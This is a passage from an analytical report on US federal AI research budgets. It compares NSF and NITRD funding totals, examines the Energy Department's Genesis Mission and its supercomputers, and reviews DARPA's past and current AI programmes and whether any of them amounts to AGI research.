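NSF spends most of its AI budget outside NAIRR. In FY2019, NSF started the National AI Research Institutes, where universities work with companies and government agencies. Each institute has to advance basic knowledge of AI, apply AI to a problem of economic importance and train students. The crop-pest model comes from one of them, the AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture. For FY2027, NSF wants new institutes to work on AI for science and on combining AI with quantum technology, partly in support of the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. It expects to spend about $200 million that year on all its research centers, which include materials and engineering centers as well as the AI institutes.

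NSF grants also fund foundational research on topics such as machine learning, computer vision, robotics and the theory behind AI algorithms. The FY2027 list includes "next-generation hardware and architectures beyond deep learning". All of today's leading models use deep learning, so a successor to it could be a step towards AGI. This is about as close as NSF's AI plans come to AGI, although "architectures" may refer to computer chips.

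These grants are small. NSF estimated the average FY2025 research grant across all fields at $192,400 a year for three years. A professor who spent a whole year's money on hardware could buy ten A100s but would have nothing left for students. Grants of this size pay for people with ideas, but researchers who want to test an idea on a larger model have to find the compute elsewhere.

The rest of the AI budget includes education, data and places to test AI. For example, NSF is offering current grantees up to $25,000 to support school teams in the Presidential AI Challenge, and it plans "programmable cloud labs" where AI helps run experiments.

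### Two sets of AI totals

By its own count, NSF planned to spend $965.2 million on AI in FY2025 and has requested $655.2 million for FY2027, a cut of 32%. The NITRD crosscut has different totals (all in millions of dollars):

| | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 request | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's own count | 635.7 (plan) | 965.2 (plan) | 655.2 | 655.2 |
| NITRD's count | 824.9 (actual) | 890.1 (estimate) | 516.7 | None yet |

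NSF counts $139 million more in AI funding for the FY2026 request than NITRD does. NSF's broader count includes about $124 million for AI in education, biology, geoscience and social science, which would explain most of the gap if NITRD left those fields out.

This cannot explain FY2024, when NITRD's figure was higher than NSF's. The most likely reason is that NSF published its figure in 2025, while NITRD's comes from a table published a year later, by which time NSF may have been counting more of its work as AI. By NSF's own count, its AI funding rose 52% between FY2024 and FY2025, even though its total budget fell. NITRD shows a rise of only 8%, so much of the increase NSF reported was probably existing work relabeled as AI.

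The FY2027 request for AI is also identical to the FY2026 one, to the nearest $10,000. Officials may have copied the old figure without recounting. If so, some of the 32% cut comes from comparing a broad count with a narrow one. But this difference is unlikely to explain the whole cut, because NITRD's figures fall by 42% between FY2025 and the FY2026 request.

### Is AI protected from the cuts?

The President's FY2027 request would cut NSF's discretionary budget by 55% from FY2025. The White House directed NSF to prioritize AI, quantum science, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing, but funding for all four would still fall, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request*.

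| | FY2025 plan ($ million) | FY2027 request ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, across NSF | 965.2 | 655.2 | −32% |
| Quantum science, across NSF | 365.5 | 231.2 | −37% |
| Biotechnology, across NSF | 413.0 | 248.6 | −40% |
| Advanced materials and manufacturing, across NSF | 578.9 | 175.9 | −70% |
| Computer science directorate | 932.7 | 346.3 | −63% |
| Mathematics and physical sciences directorate | 1,548.3 | 515.3 | −67% |
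| Polar programs | 572.8 | 497.2 | −13% |
| All discretionary funding | 8,826.0 | 3,963.2 | −55% |

Under the request, AI would fare better than most NSF fields. If officials had cut every field equally, AI would have received about $433 million. The request includes roughly $222 million more than that, and AI's share of the agency's budget would rise from 11% to 17%.

But the request protects polar programs more than AI. They would lose only 13%, and the request includes another $900 million, outside annual appropriations, for an Antarctic research ship. The ship would cost more than a year of AI research at NSF. The comparison is a little unfair, since the ship would be a one-time purchase that scientists could use for decades. Still, the White House was willing to request new money for NSF and chose not to request any for AI.

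AI research also depends on work that NSF classifies under other fields. For example, designed proteins were among the first biotechnology products of AI to reach the market, and NSF credits them to decades of investment in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. The request would cut NSF's biology directorate by 72%.

The damage could be more direct in computer science. In the FY2026 request, NSF assigned $284.5 million of its AI money to the computer science directorate. The FY2027 request has the same AI total. If NSF divides it the same way, AI would take up 82% of the directorate's budget, leaving $62 million for the rest of the field, including programming languages, networks and most of cybersecurity. AI researchers rely on all of these, partly because their models run on networks of thousands of computers.

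Fewer people would learn to do research, too. NSF estimates that its funding would support 13,000 graduate students in FY2027, down from 40,200 in FY2025. The share of proposals it funds would fall from 19% to 8%.

It is hard to say how much this would slow AI. Companies now do much of the most expensive research and can train their own staff, and cutting a telescope's budget probably won't hold back machine learning. Basic research can also take decades to produce useful results, so the effects would be slow to appear. The Protein Data Bank is evidence that applied AI needs other sciences, but it is weaker evidence that general AI does. But the cuts to mathematics and computer science would hit the fields that produce many new AI methods, and an administration that expected universities to help build AGI would have good reason to spare those fields. The White House is right that AI would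 fare better than most of NSF, but the AI budget would still shrink by about a third, so "protected" is too strong.

### Congress's alternative

Congress rejected a similar plan for FY2026, giving NSF $8.75 billion instead of the requested $3.90 billion. It kept NSF's main research account level at $7.18 billion but cut the science education account by 20%.

The 3% drop from FY2025 overstates the change. The FY2025 total included $234 million for building research facilities, but the President left that money out of an emergency designation in March 2025, so NSF could not spend it. Compared with what NSF could spend, the drop was 1%.

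The House committee's FY2027 proposal would cut NSF's budget by 20% from FY2026, while the Senate committee's would raise it slightly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists AI among the fields the committee wants NSF to support but sets no amount for it.

If AI kept its FY2025 share of NSF's budget, it would get about $766 million under the House proposal and $966 million under the Senate's. Both are more than the $655 million the President requested for AI, even though he told NSF to put AI first. The size of NSF's total budget may matter more to AI researchers than AI's priority within it.

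A larger appropriation does not guarantee more grants. Allen and Taufer note that NSF's total funding held steady in FY2025, but the agency made about 20% fewer new awards than the year before, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

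## What is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission funded to do?

NSF's researchers are short of computing power, but the Energy Department has a lot of it. In November 2025 it ran the three fastest supercomputers on the TOP500 world ranking, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Its 17 national laboratories also have decades of scientific data. Of the civilian agencies, it would be best placed to train a frontier model. Its biggest AI initiative is the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science.

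### The order and the platform

President Trump launched the mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The section of the order that establishes the mission, printed in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), gives a more modest purpose, which is to "accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery".

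The order requires the Energy Secretary to build an American Science and Security Platform, which combines supercomputers, secure cloud computing, federal datasets and automated laboratories. Scientists would use it to train foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) for particular fields, and to run AI agents that carry out several steps of a research project on their own. In biology, for example, a model might suggest a change to a microbe's genes, a robotic laboratory would test it, and the result would help improve the model's next suggestion.

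The executive order gave the Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and 270 days, until August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the department has since unveiled the platform. But an executive order cannot provide money, and this one includes the phrase "subject to available appropriations", or a close variant, seven times.

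The mission's best-known goal is to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", which means growth of about 7% a year. This goal comes from an Energy Department press release quoted by McKenzie (2025), not from the order. The order sets no measure of scientific productivity, although the Secretary must report each year on scientific advances, publications and prototypes.

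Better tools for individual fields could achieve this goal without AGI, but an AI system that could do most of the research in every field would come close to AGI. The goal is compatible with either aim, so the projects are better evidence of whether the department is pursuing AGI.

### Using AI for science and making AI more general

A model trained on fusion experiments can get much better at predicting how a plasma will behave without getting any better at chemistry or law. Making AI more general requires methods that work across subjects, such as ways to train models more efficiently or make their reasoning more reliable. One test is who else could use a project's results. A project that mainly produces a cheaper reactor applies AI, while one that mainly produces a training method OpenAI could use in its next model might help make AI more general.

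The table below applies this test to a varied sample of the Department of Energy's AI work. The nuclear energy award comes from the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), and the other entries come from its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Some of these programmes are older than the mission.

| Work | Aim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
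| Nuclear energy award, $60 million over three years | Build nuclear facilities faster and cut running costs | Applying AI |
| PROMETHEUS | Use AI to design, license, build and run a reactor in half the usual time | Applying AI |
| Geothermal exploration | Combine foundation models of the subsurface to find hidden heat sources | Applying AI |
| Fusion | Speed up plasma simulations and help operate fusion machines | Applying AI |
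| Nuclear nonproliferation | Detect foreign weapons development | Applying AI |
| Particle physics data | Prepare huge datasets for AI | Supplies |
| Nuclear threat assessment | Evaluate how AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability | Testing AI |
| Mathematics and computer science | Improve reasoning, training and efficiency in scientific AI | Partly general |
| Self-improving models | Develop AI models that improve themselves, for use in science | Unclear |

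One reactor programme is developing a "Frontier-AI prototype" to help companies find engineering lessons in the records of the Fast Flux Test Facility, an old research reactor. The name can be misleading because it sounds like a rival to ChatGPT.

The self-improving models are harder to classify because the term could mean two things. It could describe models that learn from each new round of experiments, like the one in the biology example, or systems that design their own successors, which some AI researchers expect to lead to AGI. Government funding for the second kind would be strong evidence of an aim to build AGI. The department says the models will support "AI-driven scientific research and discovery", which fits the first meaning better. The money came from the 2025 reconciliation act, and the department's overview of its AI spending gives no amount.

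The Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme covers the mathematics and computer science. It had $117.0 million for AI in FY2026, or 13% of the department's AI total. The programme also adapts AI to particular sciences, so the share that might make AI more general is probably less than 13%. Companies could use some of the programme's results, especially on efficient training.

Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told Nuwer (2026, *Darío Gil*) that AI and quantum computers are "the new scientific instruments of our time", comparing them to telescopes and microscopes. He also wants systems that can "learn, adapt, reason and experiment". The order, however, calls for separate foundation models for different scientific fields, which together could cover much of science without any one of them being general. The research teams will get access to companies' models for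 more general abilities.

### How the department divides its AI money

The Energy Department publishes its own AI crosscut. Grouped by purpose, the figures are as follows, in millions of dollars.

| | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 274.0 | 372.7 | 370.4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 118.3 | 219.8 | 161.6 |
| Nonproliferation and naval reactors | 57.3 | 62.8 | 63.1 |
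| Energy, including grid security | 316.4 | 226.1 | 160.2 |
| New Office of AI and Quantum | 0 | 0 | 1,200.0 |
| Administration and other | 3.0 | 7.5 | 13.8 |
| Total | 769.0 | 888.9 | 1,969.0 |

In FY2026, science received 42% of the money, energy 25% and nuclear weapons another 25%. Excluding ARPA-E, the department's agency for risky energy research, AI funding for energy rose by 14% from FY2025 and the department's total rose by 36%. Energy funding appears to fall when ARPA-E is included because the FY2025 figure contains $117.5 million from the agency, while its later amounts are still "TBD".

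This crosscut is broader than the NITRD one, which put the department's AI research at $645.7 million in FY2025. The department also counts the cost of buying and using commercial AI tools. Almost three-quarters of the difference between the two totals is at NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, where the department counts about twice as much AI funding as NITRD does.

The FY2027 request would more than double the department's AI funding, but without the new office, that funding would fall by 13%. The total may overstate AI funding, because the department counts the new office's entire budget as AI and none of it as quantum research, which it tallies separately.

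A large budget can reveal little about AI, as the nuclear weapons account shows. The request would raise the account by 35%, to $27.4 billion, but cut its AI funding by 26%. Part of the cut could reflect the end of NNSA's one-time $115 million from the 2025 reconciliation act, but it is unclear whether the FY2026 figure includes that money. The requested AI funding, less than 1% of the account, would extend pilot projects and put some of them into early use.

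The Office of Science's budget is better evidence that AI is a priority. The office's AI funding would barely change, while its total budget would fall 13%, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. The gap is largest in biological and environmental research, where total funding would fall 54% and AI funding only 3%.

### The $1.2 billion request

The department wants the $1.2 billion for "multiple new AI supercomputers", for running supercomputers at the national laboratories, and for the Genesis Mission more broadly. It doesn't say how much would go to each.

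Official accounts differ on where the $1.2 billion would come from. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the administration planned to transfer unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law. The House Science Committee describes the funding as a reallocation from the Office of Science. The Service's account is more specific and probably correct about the legal source. The committee's account fits the overall change in priorities, because the request would cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, almost as much as the new office would get.

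The source of the money matters because it shows what the administration was willing to give up for AI. The administration opposed spending on things like renewable energy and electric vehicles and also wanted to cancel $15.2 billion of the infrastructure law's money for them, so it would have given up little by using another $1.2 billion for AI. Cutting physics, chemistry and biology is a bigger sacrifice, particularly in a mission to speed up science. Unspent balances are also one-time money, which would not cover the cost of running a supercomputer in later years.

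Congress has so far refused the transfer. The House Appropriations Committee's bill, released in May 2026, left it out and gave the new office no money. The bill also left out a separate $3.5 billion transfer for power plants, but it would increase AI funding elsewhere. This suggests that appropriators may have objected more to the source of the money than to AI.

The House bill would give the Office of Science $8.53 billion, which is $275 million more than in FY2026 and $1.39 billion more than the request. Advanced Scientific Computing Research would get $1.18 billion, also above the request. In its summary, the House Appropriations Committee promises more support for AI, including Genesis, but gives no separate amount for the mission. In *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill*, Picon (2026) describes the department as more focused on nuclear weapons, AI and computing than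 ever before.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft in November. The draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three of the department's offices, Wilkinson reports. That maximum is 39% of what the White House wanted for the new office alone. It may not be an increase, because existing AI programmes could count towards it. For comparison, the department's AI funding in FY2026 was $888.9 million, although not all of that was for Genesis.

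| FY2027 | Office of AI and Quantum | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | $1.2 billion | Included in the new office and other programmes |
| House committee | 0 | Support, but no separate amount in the summary |
| Senate committee | Request rejected | Up to about $467.8 million |
| Enacted by 8 December 2026 | None | None |

In the meantime the department is running on stopgap funding at FY2026 rates. The new office had no FY2026 money, so any supercomputers that depend on its budget would probably count as new starts and have to wait.

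Gil is lobbying hard for more funding. He told Wilkinson that the mission is "limited by funding" and would take a decade. According to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he also wants Congress to write the mission into law, which would make it harder for a later president to drop but would not fund it.

### The awards so far

The department has started awarding money without waiting for its new office. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for projects that apply AI to science, mostly at national laboratories. Zhang (2025) reports in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that this included $30 million for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The announcement came less than three weeks after the President's order. Choosing research projects normally takes months, so the department had almost certainly planned most of these before the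 order.

The first competition designed for Genesis offered $293 million. The department received more than 5,000 applications and selected 278 in July 2026, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four.

If these projects share the full $293 million, they will average about $1.1 million each, or about $840,000 without the $60 million nuclear project. That amount could pay a small team for a year or two but is far too little to train a frontier model. The teams will also get computing time and access to commercial models, which may be worth more to some of them than the cash. The department can still cancel a selection while it negotiates the terms.

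*Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports another round in October, with $159 million for "phase II" projects and $96 million for early-career researchers. Some of this may come from the original $293 million. The announcements total $868 million if none overlap, and as little as $613 million if the phase II awards came from the July competition's budget and the early-career awards are not part of Genesis. Some projects last several years, so neither total is comparable with an annual budget.

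### What is in the "$5 billion"?

In July 2026, the government pledged $5 billion to the mission, much more than these awards, by combining commitments from about 15 agencies. The 278 projects came from the Energy Department's $293 million competition, which is less than 6% of that total, although Stan's summary describes the $5 billion as funding them.

Kovac reports that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. It would pay for research awards, datasets and research facilities, among other things. The pledge exceeds the FY2025 NITRD total, so it must cover several years, include spending that NITRD does not count as AI research, or both.

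The White House did not say how much of the money was new. The FY2026 appropriations for NSF, NASA and the Energy Department became law in January 2026, six months before the pledge, and Congress has not finished the FY2027 bills. The agencies could therefore promise only money they already had or hoped to get. As of 8 December 2026, Congress had not appropriated any of the $5 billion in response to the pledge.

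Some of the money could still be new to AI. Suppose NASA has $10 million for analyzing telescope images. If it cancels a conventional project and funds an AI one, AI research gains $10 million, although NASA's budget stays the same. If NASA instead adds an existing AI project to the Genesis list, AI research gains nothing. The $10 million would count towards the $5 billion in either case, so we can't tell how much of the total is new to AI without a list of grants.

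Overall research funding is expected to fall in 2027, which suggests that new money is a small part of the total. At the same hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, and he said he did not know the details. NSF can hardly provide much extra money for Genesis if its own budget shrinks as requested.

### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. The enacted budget partly supports him. Between FY2025 and FY2026, AI funding in the Office of Science's six largest research programmes rose by $98 million, while their total funding rose by $221 million. Non-AI funding therefore grew by $123 million, or 1.7%, which is probably less than inflation but does not indicate a large diversion.

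Funding patterns vary by field. In biological and environmental research, AI funding rose by $7.5 million while the programme's total fell by $16 million, so funding for other work fell by $23.5 million. Budget totals also don't show which proposals a programme rejects. A manager could favor Genesis projects and turn down good research that doesn't use AI without changing the programme's total.

For FY2027 Gil's position is harder to defend, because the administration requested almost the same amount for AI in the Office of Science and $1.1 billion less for everything else. Congress seems unlikely to agree to cuts on that scale, but the request shows what the administration was willing to give up. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be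 part of a larger research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work. This concern is practical as well as political, because scientific AI models must be trained on data from new experiments and have their predictions checked by them.

### Industry's $2.5 billion

Wilkinson reports that companies have pledged another $2.5 billion to Genesis in computing time, access to models, tokens and other support. Companies usually charge for AI models by the token, so a grant of tokens is prepaid use of a model. About 70 organizations have joined the mission's consortium, up from about 40 in July.

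The pledge is more than twice the size of the rejected $1.2 billion request and over five times the Senate's ceiling, but the figures are not directly comparable. The department can spend an appropriation on salaries, buildings or a different supplier, whereas it can use a company's tokens only for that company's models.

In-kind support also affects who controls the mission's most general technology. Tokens let scientists use a frontier model to plan experiments or write code, but the company keeps the model and decides how to train the next one. Computing time is more flexible because researchers could use it to train their own models. Without a breakdown of the $2.5 billion, it is unclear how much could be used for such training. None of it is federal spending, but the department's willingness to rely on it suggests that officials are content to let companies build the general-purpose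 models.

### Could the supercomputers train a frontier model?

The supercomputers could change that, because a large enough one can train almost any kind of AI model. Tech Policy Press reports that Gil has been vocal about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity. The order requires computers that can support "large-scale model training, simulation, and inference" (inference means running a trained model). In its AI crosscut, the department does not say how many chips the supercomputers funded by the new office would have, where they would be or who would own them.

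The department had announced other machines before the order. In October 2025 it presented plans with NVIDIA and Oracle for two systems at Argonne. Solstice would have 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Equinox would have 10,000. It also announced two systems with AMD, called Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. These plans rely on companies for some of the investment. In return, the companies may share the computing time, which they could use for their own purposes.

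Solstice would be large enough to train a frontier model. A Blackwell GPU can perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At the same 40% efficiency as in the NAIRR example, its 100,000 GPUs would perform about 9 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second. Solstice could therefore complete a training run the size of GPT-4's, roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, in under three days.

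The machines' stated purpose is science. NVIDIA said that researchers would use the Argonne machines to train "frontier and reasoning models" for open science, meaning research that scientists can publish. Such a model could turn out to be quite general, since reasoning about chemistry and physics draws on mathematics, programming and language. But none of the planned machines is officially intended to train a general-purpose frontier model that would compete with those of OpenAI or Google.

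How the department allocates computing time would be better evidence of its aims than the number of chips. If the 278 Genesis teams shared Solstice equally, each would have about 360 GPUs, which is plenty for a specialized scientific model. A single training run with fifty times GPT-4's compute would occupy the whole machine for more than four months, and all the teams would have to work elsewhere.

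## What kind of AI research does DARPA fund?

DARPA pays universities and companies to work on problems that its staff choose, and has no laboratories of its own. It has funded AI since the 1960s, and in the 1980s it tried to build machines with a broad range of human abilities, so it is a natural place to look for federal research on AGI.

### How a programme works

Most DARPA money goes to programmes that last a few years. A programme manager, usually a scientist or engineer who joins the agency for three to five years, picks a problem, sets technical targets and hires several teams to meet them. DARPA can drop a team that misses its targets. Managers can also first test an idea with small grants, which DARPA calls "seedlings" and describes as moving a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

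The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2018) describes a culture of risk-taking and tolerance for failure, which affects how to read DARPA's budget. A programme's targets show unusually clearly what the money is for, but they mostly reflect what one manager wanted and the agency's leaders approved. Readers can infer little from the end of a programme, because DARPA ends successful ones too.

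### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to a Japanese government project to build intelligent computers. DARPA planned to develop faster chips and computers and use them to run AI software for vision, speech understanding and reasoning. It then planned to use the same underlying technology in three military systems: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy.

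The initiative cost about $1 billion over ten years, or a little under $300 million a year in today's money. That is close to what DARPA now spends on AI, although much of the 1980s money went to chips and computers.

By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road at about 20 kilometers an hour, but it had trouble with shadows and changing light. For reasoning, the researchers relied on expert systems, which are programs built from rules supplied by human experts. These programs tended to fail in situations the experts had not foreseen. The parts of the plan also depended on each other. Researchers whose vision programs needed much faster computers had to wait for them, and the computers' designers could not be sure what those programs would need.

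Budgets tightened in the mid-1980s. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, who thought researchers had oversold AI, took over DARPA's computing office and cut its AI funding. The agency moved towards high-performance computing, where progress was easier to measure. Congress backed that field with a 1991 law that launched what is now the NITRD programme, according to the National Science and Technology Council. Strategic Computing was over by 1993. It had helped to advance speech recognition and parallel computers but had not produced the broad machine intelligence its planners wanted.

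This is the clearest earlier case of federal money aimed at broad AI, but the goal fell well short of AGI because the three systems would have done military jobs rather than most intellectual work.

### AI Next

In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years. DARPA divided AI into three waves. In the first, programmers wrote rules by hand, as in expert systems. In the second, programs learned patterns from data. DARPA wanted AI Next to bring about the third, in which machines would understand context, explain their conclusions and adapt to new situations.

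One programme from this period, Machine Common Sense, came close to studying general intelligence. Some of its researchers built systems meant to learn about objects, places and people as infants do, and tested them against what children understand by the age of 18 months. For example, a child of that age expects a ball to still exist after it rolls behind a screen. Knowledge like this is useful for almost any physical task, but an AI system could have all of it and still be unable to do most intellectual work.

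The $2 billion covered existing programmes as well as new ones, so funding rose by less than that amount. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows basic research in mathematics and computer science rising 26%, from $174.7 million in FY2018 to $220.8 million requested for FY2020. DARPA planned for this funding to peak at $236.7 million in FY2021 and fall to $213.6 million by FY2023. The money also paid for work other than AI, and DARPA funded AI from other accounts too, but the plan doesn't suggest that DARPA expected a lasting surge in basic AI research.

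DARPA followed AI Next with AI Forward, an initiative that emphasizes trustworthy AI. Granted AI, a grant-search company, puts AI Forward's FY2025 budget at $310 million. DARPA's AI total in the NITRD tables for that year is only slightly higher.

### More money for electronics than for AI

The NITRD tables show DARPA spending more than twice as much on electronics as on AI. These are its three largest areas of computing research, in millions of dollars:

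| | FY2024 (actual) | FY2025 (estimated) | FY2026 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| Electronics | 677.2 | 730.8 | 1,001.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 185.4 | 261.9 | 195.6 |

The FY2026 request would have cut AI funding by 25% and raised electronics funding by 37%. The proposed $270.4 million increase for electronics was larger than the entire AI request. Since both fields are in the same agency's budget, this is fairly good evidence that the administration gave chips priority over AI research at DARPA.

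DARPA funds chip research that could speed up AI. In 2024, for example, it awarded $840 million to the University of Texas at Austin to develop chips that stack several components in one package. These chips could also be used in radars and satellites.

Funding for the two fields is harder to track into FY2027. The Department of War's list of research accounts, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), has no AI total for DARPA. DARPA also reorganized its accounts in FY2026. In FY2025 it had two lines for electronics, totaling $769.5 million. Most of its applied research is now in a line called "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics". This line covers electronics, materials, quantum technology, cybersecurity and AI as well as logistics, according to HigherGov's *Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics*. An increase in it could go to AI, chips or something else.

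| DARPA, $ million | FY2026 enacted | FY2026 with reconciliation money | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 345.1 | 357.6 | 387.6 |
| Making, maintaining, supply chain and logistics | 1,318.4 | 1,568.4 | 1,624.5 |
| All of DARPA | 4,321.5 | 4,788.5 | 5,039.4 |

DARPA's total would rise by 17% from the regular FY2026 appropriation, but by only 5% if the FY2026 figure includes reconciliation money.

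Leaving out reconciliation money, the administration wanted to increase DARPA's funding for basic research by 12% and cut the rest of the Pentagon's by 12%. DARPA's basic research money pays for medicine, materials and microelectronics as well as AI. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, a summary of DARPA's FY2026 plans for basic research, lists mathematics and computer science as the largest part, but even that part includes quantum computing and the translation of old software into safer programming languages.

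DARPA also requested $974.0 million in FY2026 for a project called DARPA Advanced Technology Development, according to Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026). HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* describes the project as funding for classified programmes. The sum is four times DARPA's AI request for that year, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it involves AI. The Pentagon classes the project as advanced technology development, a later stage than basic research, so it is less likely to include work on entirely new methods.

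### Five current programmes

The Pentagon's list of accounts does not break out individual programmes. The limits on awards give some idea of their size.

**CLARA** combines machine learning, which finds patterns in data, with automated reasoning, which draws conclusions from explicit rules. According to DARPA's *CLARA*, companies usually add reasoning tools to a language model, which gives only weak assurance that the result is right. CLARA researchers are instead trying to build machine learning and reasoning together.

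Suppose an AI system plans a route for a convoy. In the usual approach, a language model proposes a route and a separate program checks it. In the kind of system DARPA wants from CLARA, a learned component might estimate how much weight each bridge can bear, and a reasoning component would use those estimates and the traffic rules to derive a route, along with a proof people can understand. The proof shows only that the route follows from the estimates and rules, so a wrong estimate for a bridge could still produce a dangerous route with a valid proof.

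DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated proofs and vetted building blocks of logic. Teams must also show that their methods are computationally efficient and can handle large, complex problems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. CLARA awards are up to $2 million over two years. The method is general and could be used in medicine and finance as well as military command.

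**expMath** aims to speed up pure mathematics. Mathematicians often prove a difficult theorem by breaking it into smaller results, called lemmas, and proving each one separately. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* describes finding useful lemmas as slow, manual work and says that a wide gap separates AI from research in pure mathematics. That description is out of date, because commercial models can now prove research-level theorems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers consider expMath to use artificial intelligence (AI) for fundamentally reshaping mathematics* reports that the programme will be judged by performance on professional-level mathematics. The programme has no particular military task.

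A system that can break down hard problems could be useful far beyond mathematics, but progress in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. A computer can check a formal proof automatically, which gives an AI system a reliable way to learn from its mistakes, but there is no equivalent check for a legal argument or a business plan.

**MATHBAC** is about the mathematics of communication between AI agents. In its April 2026 announcement, *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)*, DARPA asks for research on the fundamentals of "collective agentic intelligence", not for applications or products. Success would presumably mean a theory that predicts when a group of agents can solve problems that its members cannot solve alone. According to Granted AI, the programme runs for 34 months, with awards of up to $2 million in the first phase, which lasts about 16 months. MATHBAC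 is probably the closest of the five programmes to research on general intelligence, because its subject is intelligence itself, not a particular application.

Under **DICE**, an autonomy program, researchers are to develop theory and algorithms for AI systems that coordinate without a central controller, according to Granted AI. A sensible test would be whether a group can finish its task after losing some members or its radio link. The method could work for delivery robots as well as drones, but the military particularly needs it because an enemy can jam communications.

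**SABER** has the most direct military purpose. DARPA justifies the programme by pointing to AI-enabled systems in recent conflicts and research showing how brittle AI can be under attack. The agency wants a team of specialists who can find weaknesses in the military's battlefield AI systems by attacking them under realistic conditions. This work makes AI more secure but does not make it more general.

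Some programmes are very small. According to Granted AI's *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026*, DARPA expected to spend at most $5.9 million in total on ML2P, which studies how much energy machine learning uses.

### Is this the nearest thing to federal AGI research?

Some of the AI research DARPA funds could arguably contribute to AGI. CLARA, expMath, MATHBAC and DICE all seek methods that could work in many fields, and a company trying to build AGI would want AI that can prove its answers, break down hard problems and work in groups. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, describes CLARA as creating new foundations, and the Pentagon classes the programme as basic research.

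DARPA can also fund ideas that companies neglect. In a June 2026 call for proposals, it asked for unconventional approaches and excluded research that would mainly bring gradual improvements. Companies have strong reasons to keep improving methods that already work, whereas a DARPA manager can pay for an alternative that will probably fail. Even small sums can matter. Apple's Siri, for example, grew out of a DARPA-funded project at SRI International, a research institute in California.

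But DARPA's AI funding is too small to build a frontier model. If one training run costs $1 billion, the agency's entire FY2026 AI request would cover about a quarter of it. A CLARA team with the maximum award has $1 million a year. If it employed three researchers at $300,000 each, the remaining $100,000 would rent 50,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour, the same number as in the NAIRR example. The team could therefore test its ideas only on small models.

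The goals are also narrower than they look, because a method that applies to many fields can still produce systems that each work in only one. CLARA depends on vetted rules, so a CLARA system that plans convoys cannot advise doctors until someone supplies the medical rules. SABER and much of CLARA aim to make AI safer to rely on rather than to extend what it can do.

The National Science and Technology Council lists perception, learning, planning and reasoning among the abilities that federal research should advance, and these cover much of what AGI would need. But it also says that federal AI research "intentionally complements industry investments". DARPA's portfolio fits that description well, because the agency funds research on proofs, security and theory that companies might otherwise neglect.

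NSF could also be considered the nearest equivalent. It spends more than DARPA on programmes mainly about AI, and its grants support general methods too. The case for DARPA is somewhat stronger because a programme manager there can direct several teams toward one goal, while NSF mostly chooses among ideas that researchers propose.

DARPA's AI budget is about as large per year as Strategic Computing's was, after inflation, so its size alone doesn't show whether the agency is pursuing artificial general intelligence. The bigger difference is that Strategic Computing had a single plan for combining vision, speech and reasoning in working machines. DARPA's current programmes have separate goals and end dates, and none of the five is meant to combine the others' results into a more general system.

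## What is the Pentagon buying with its AI budget?

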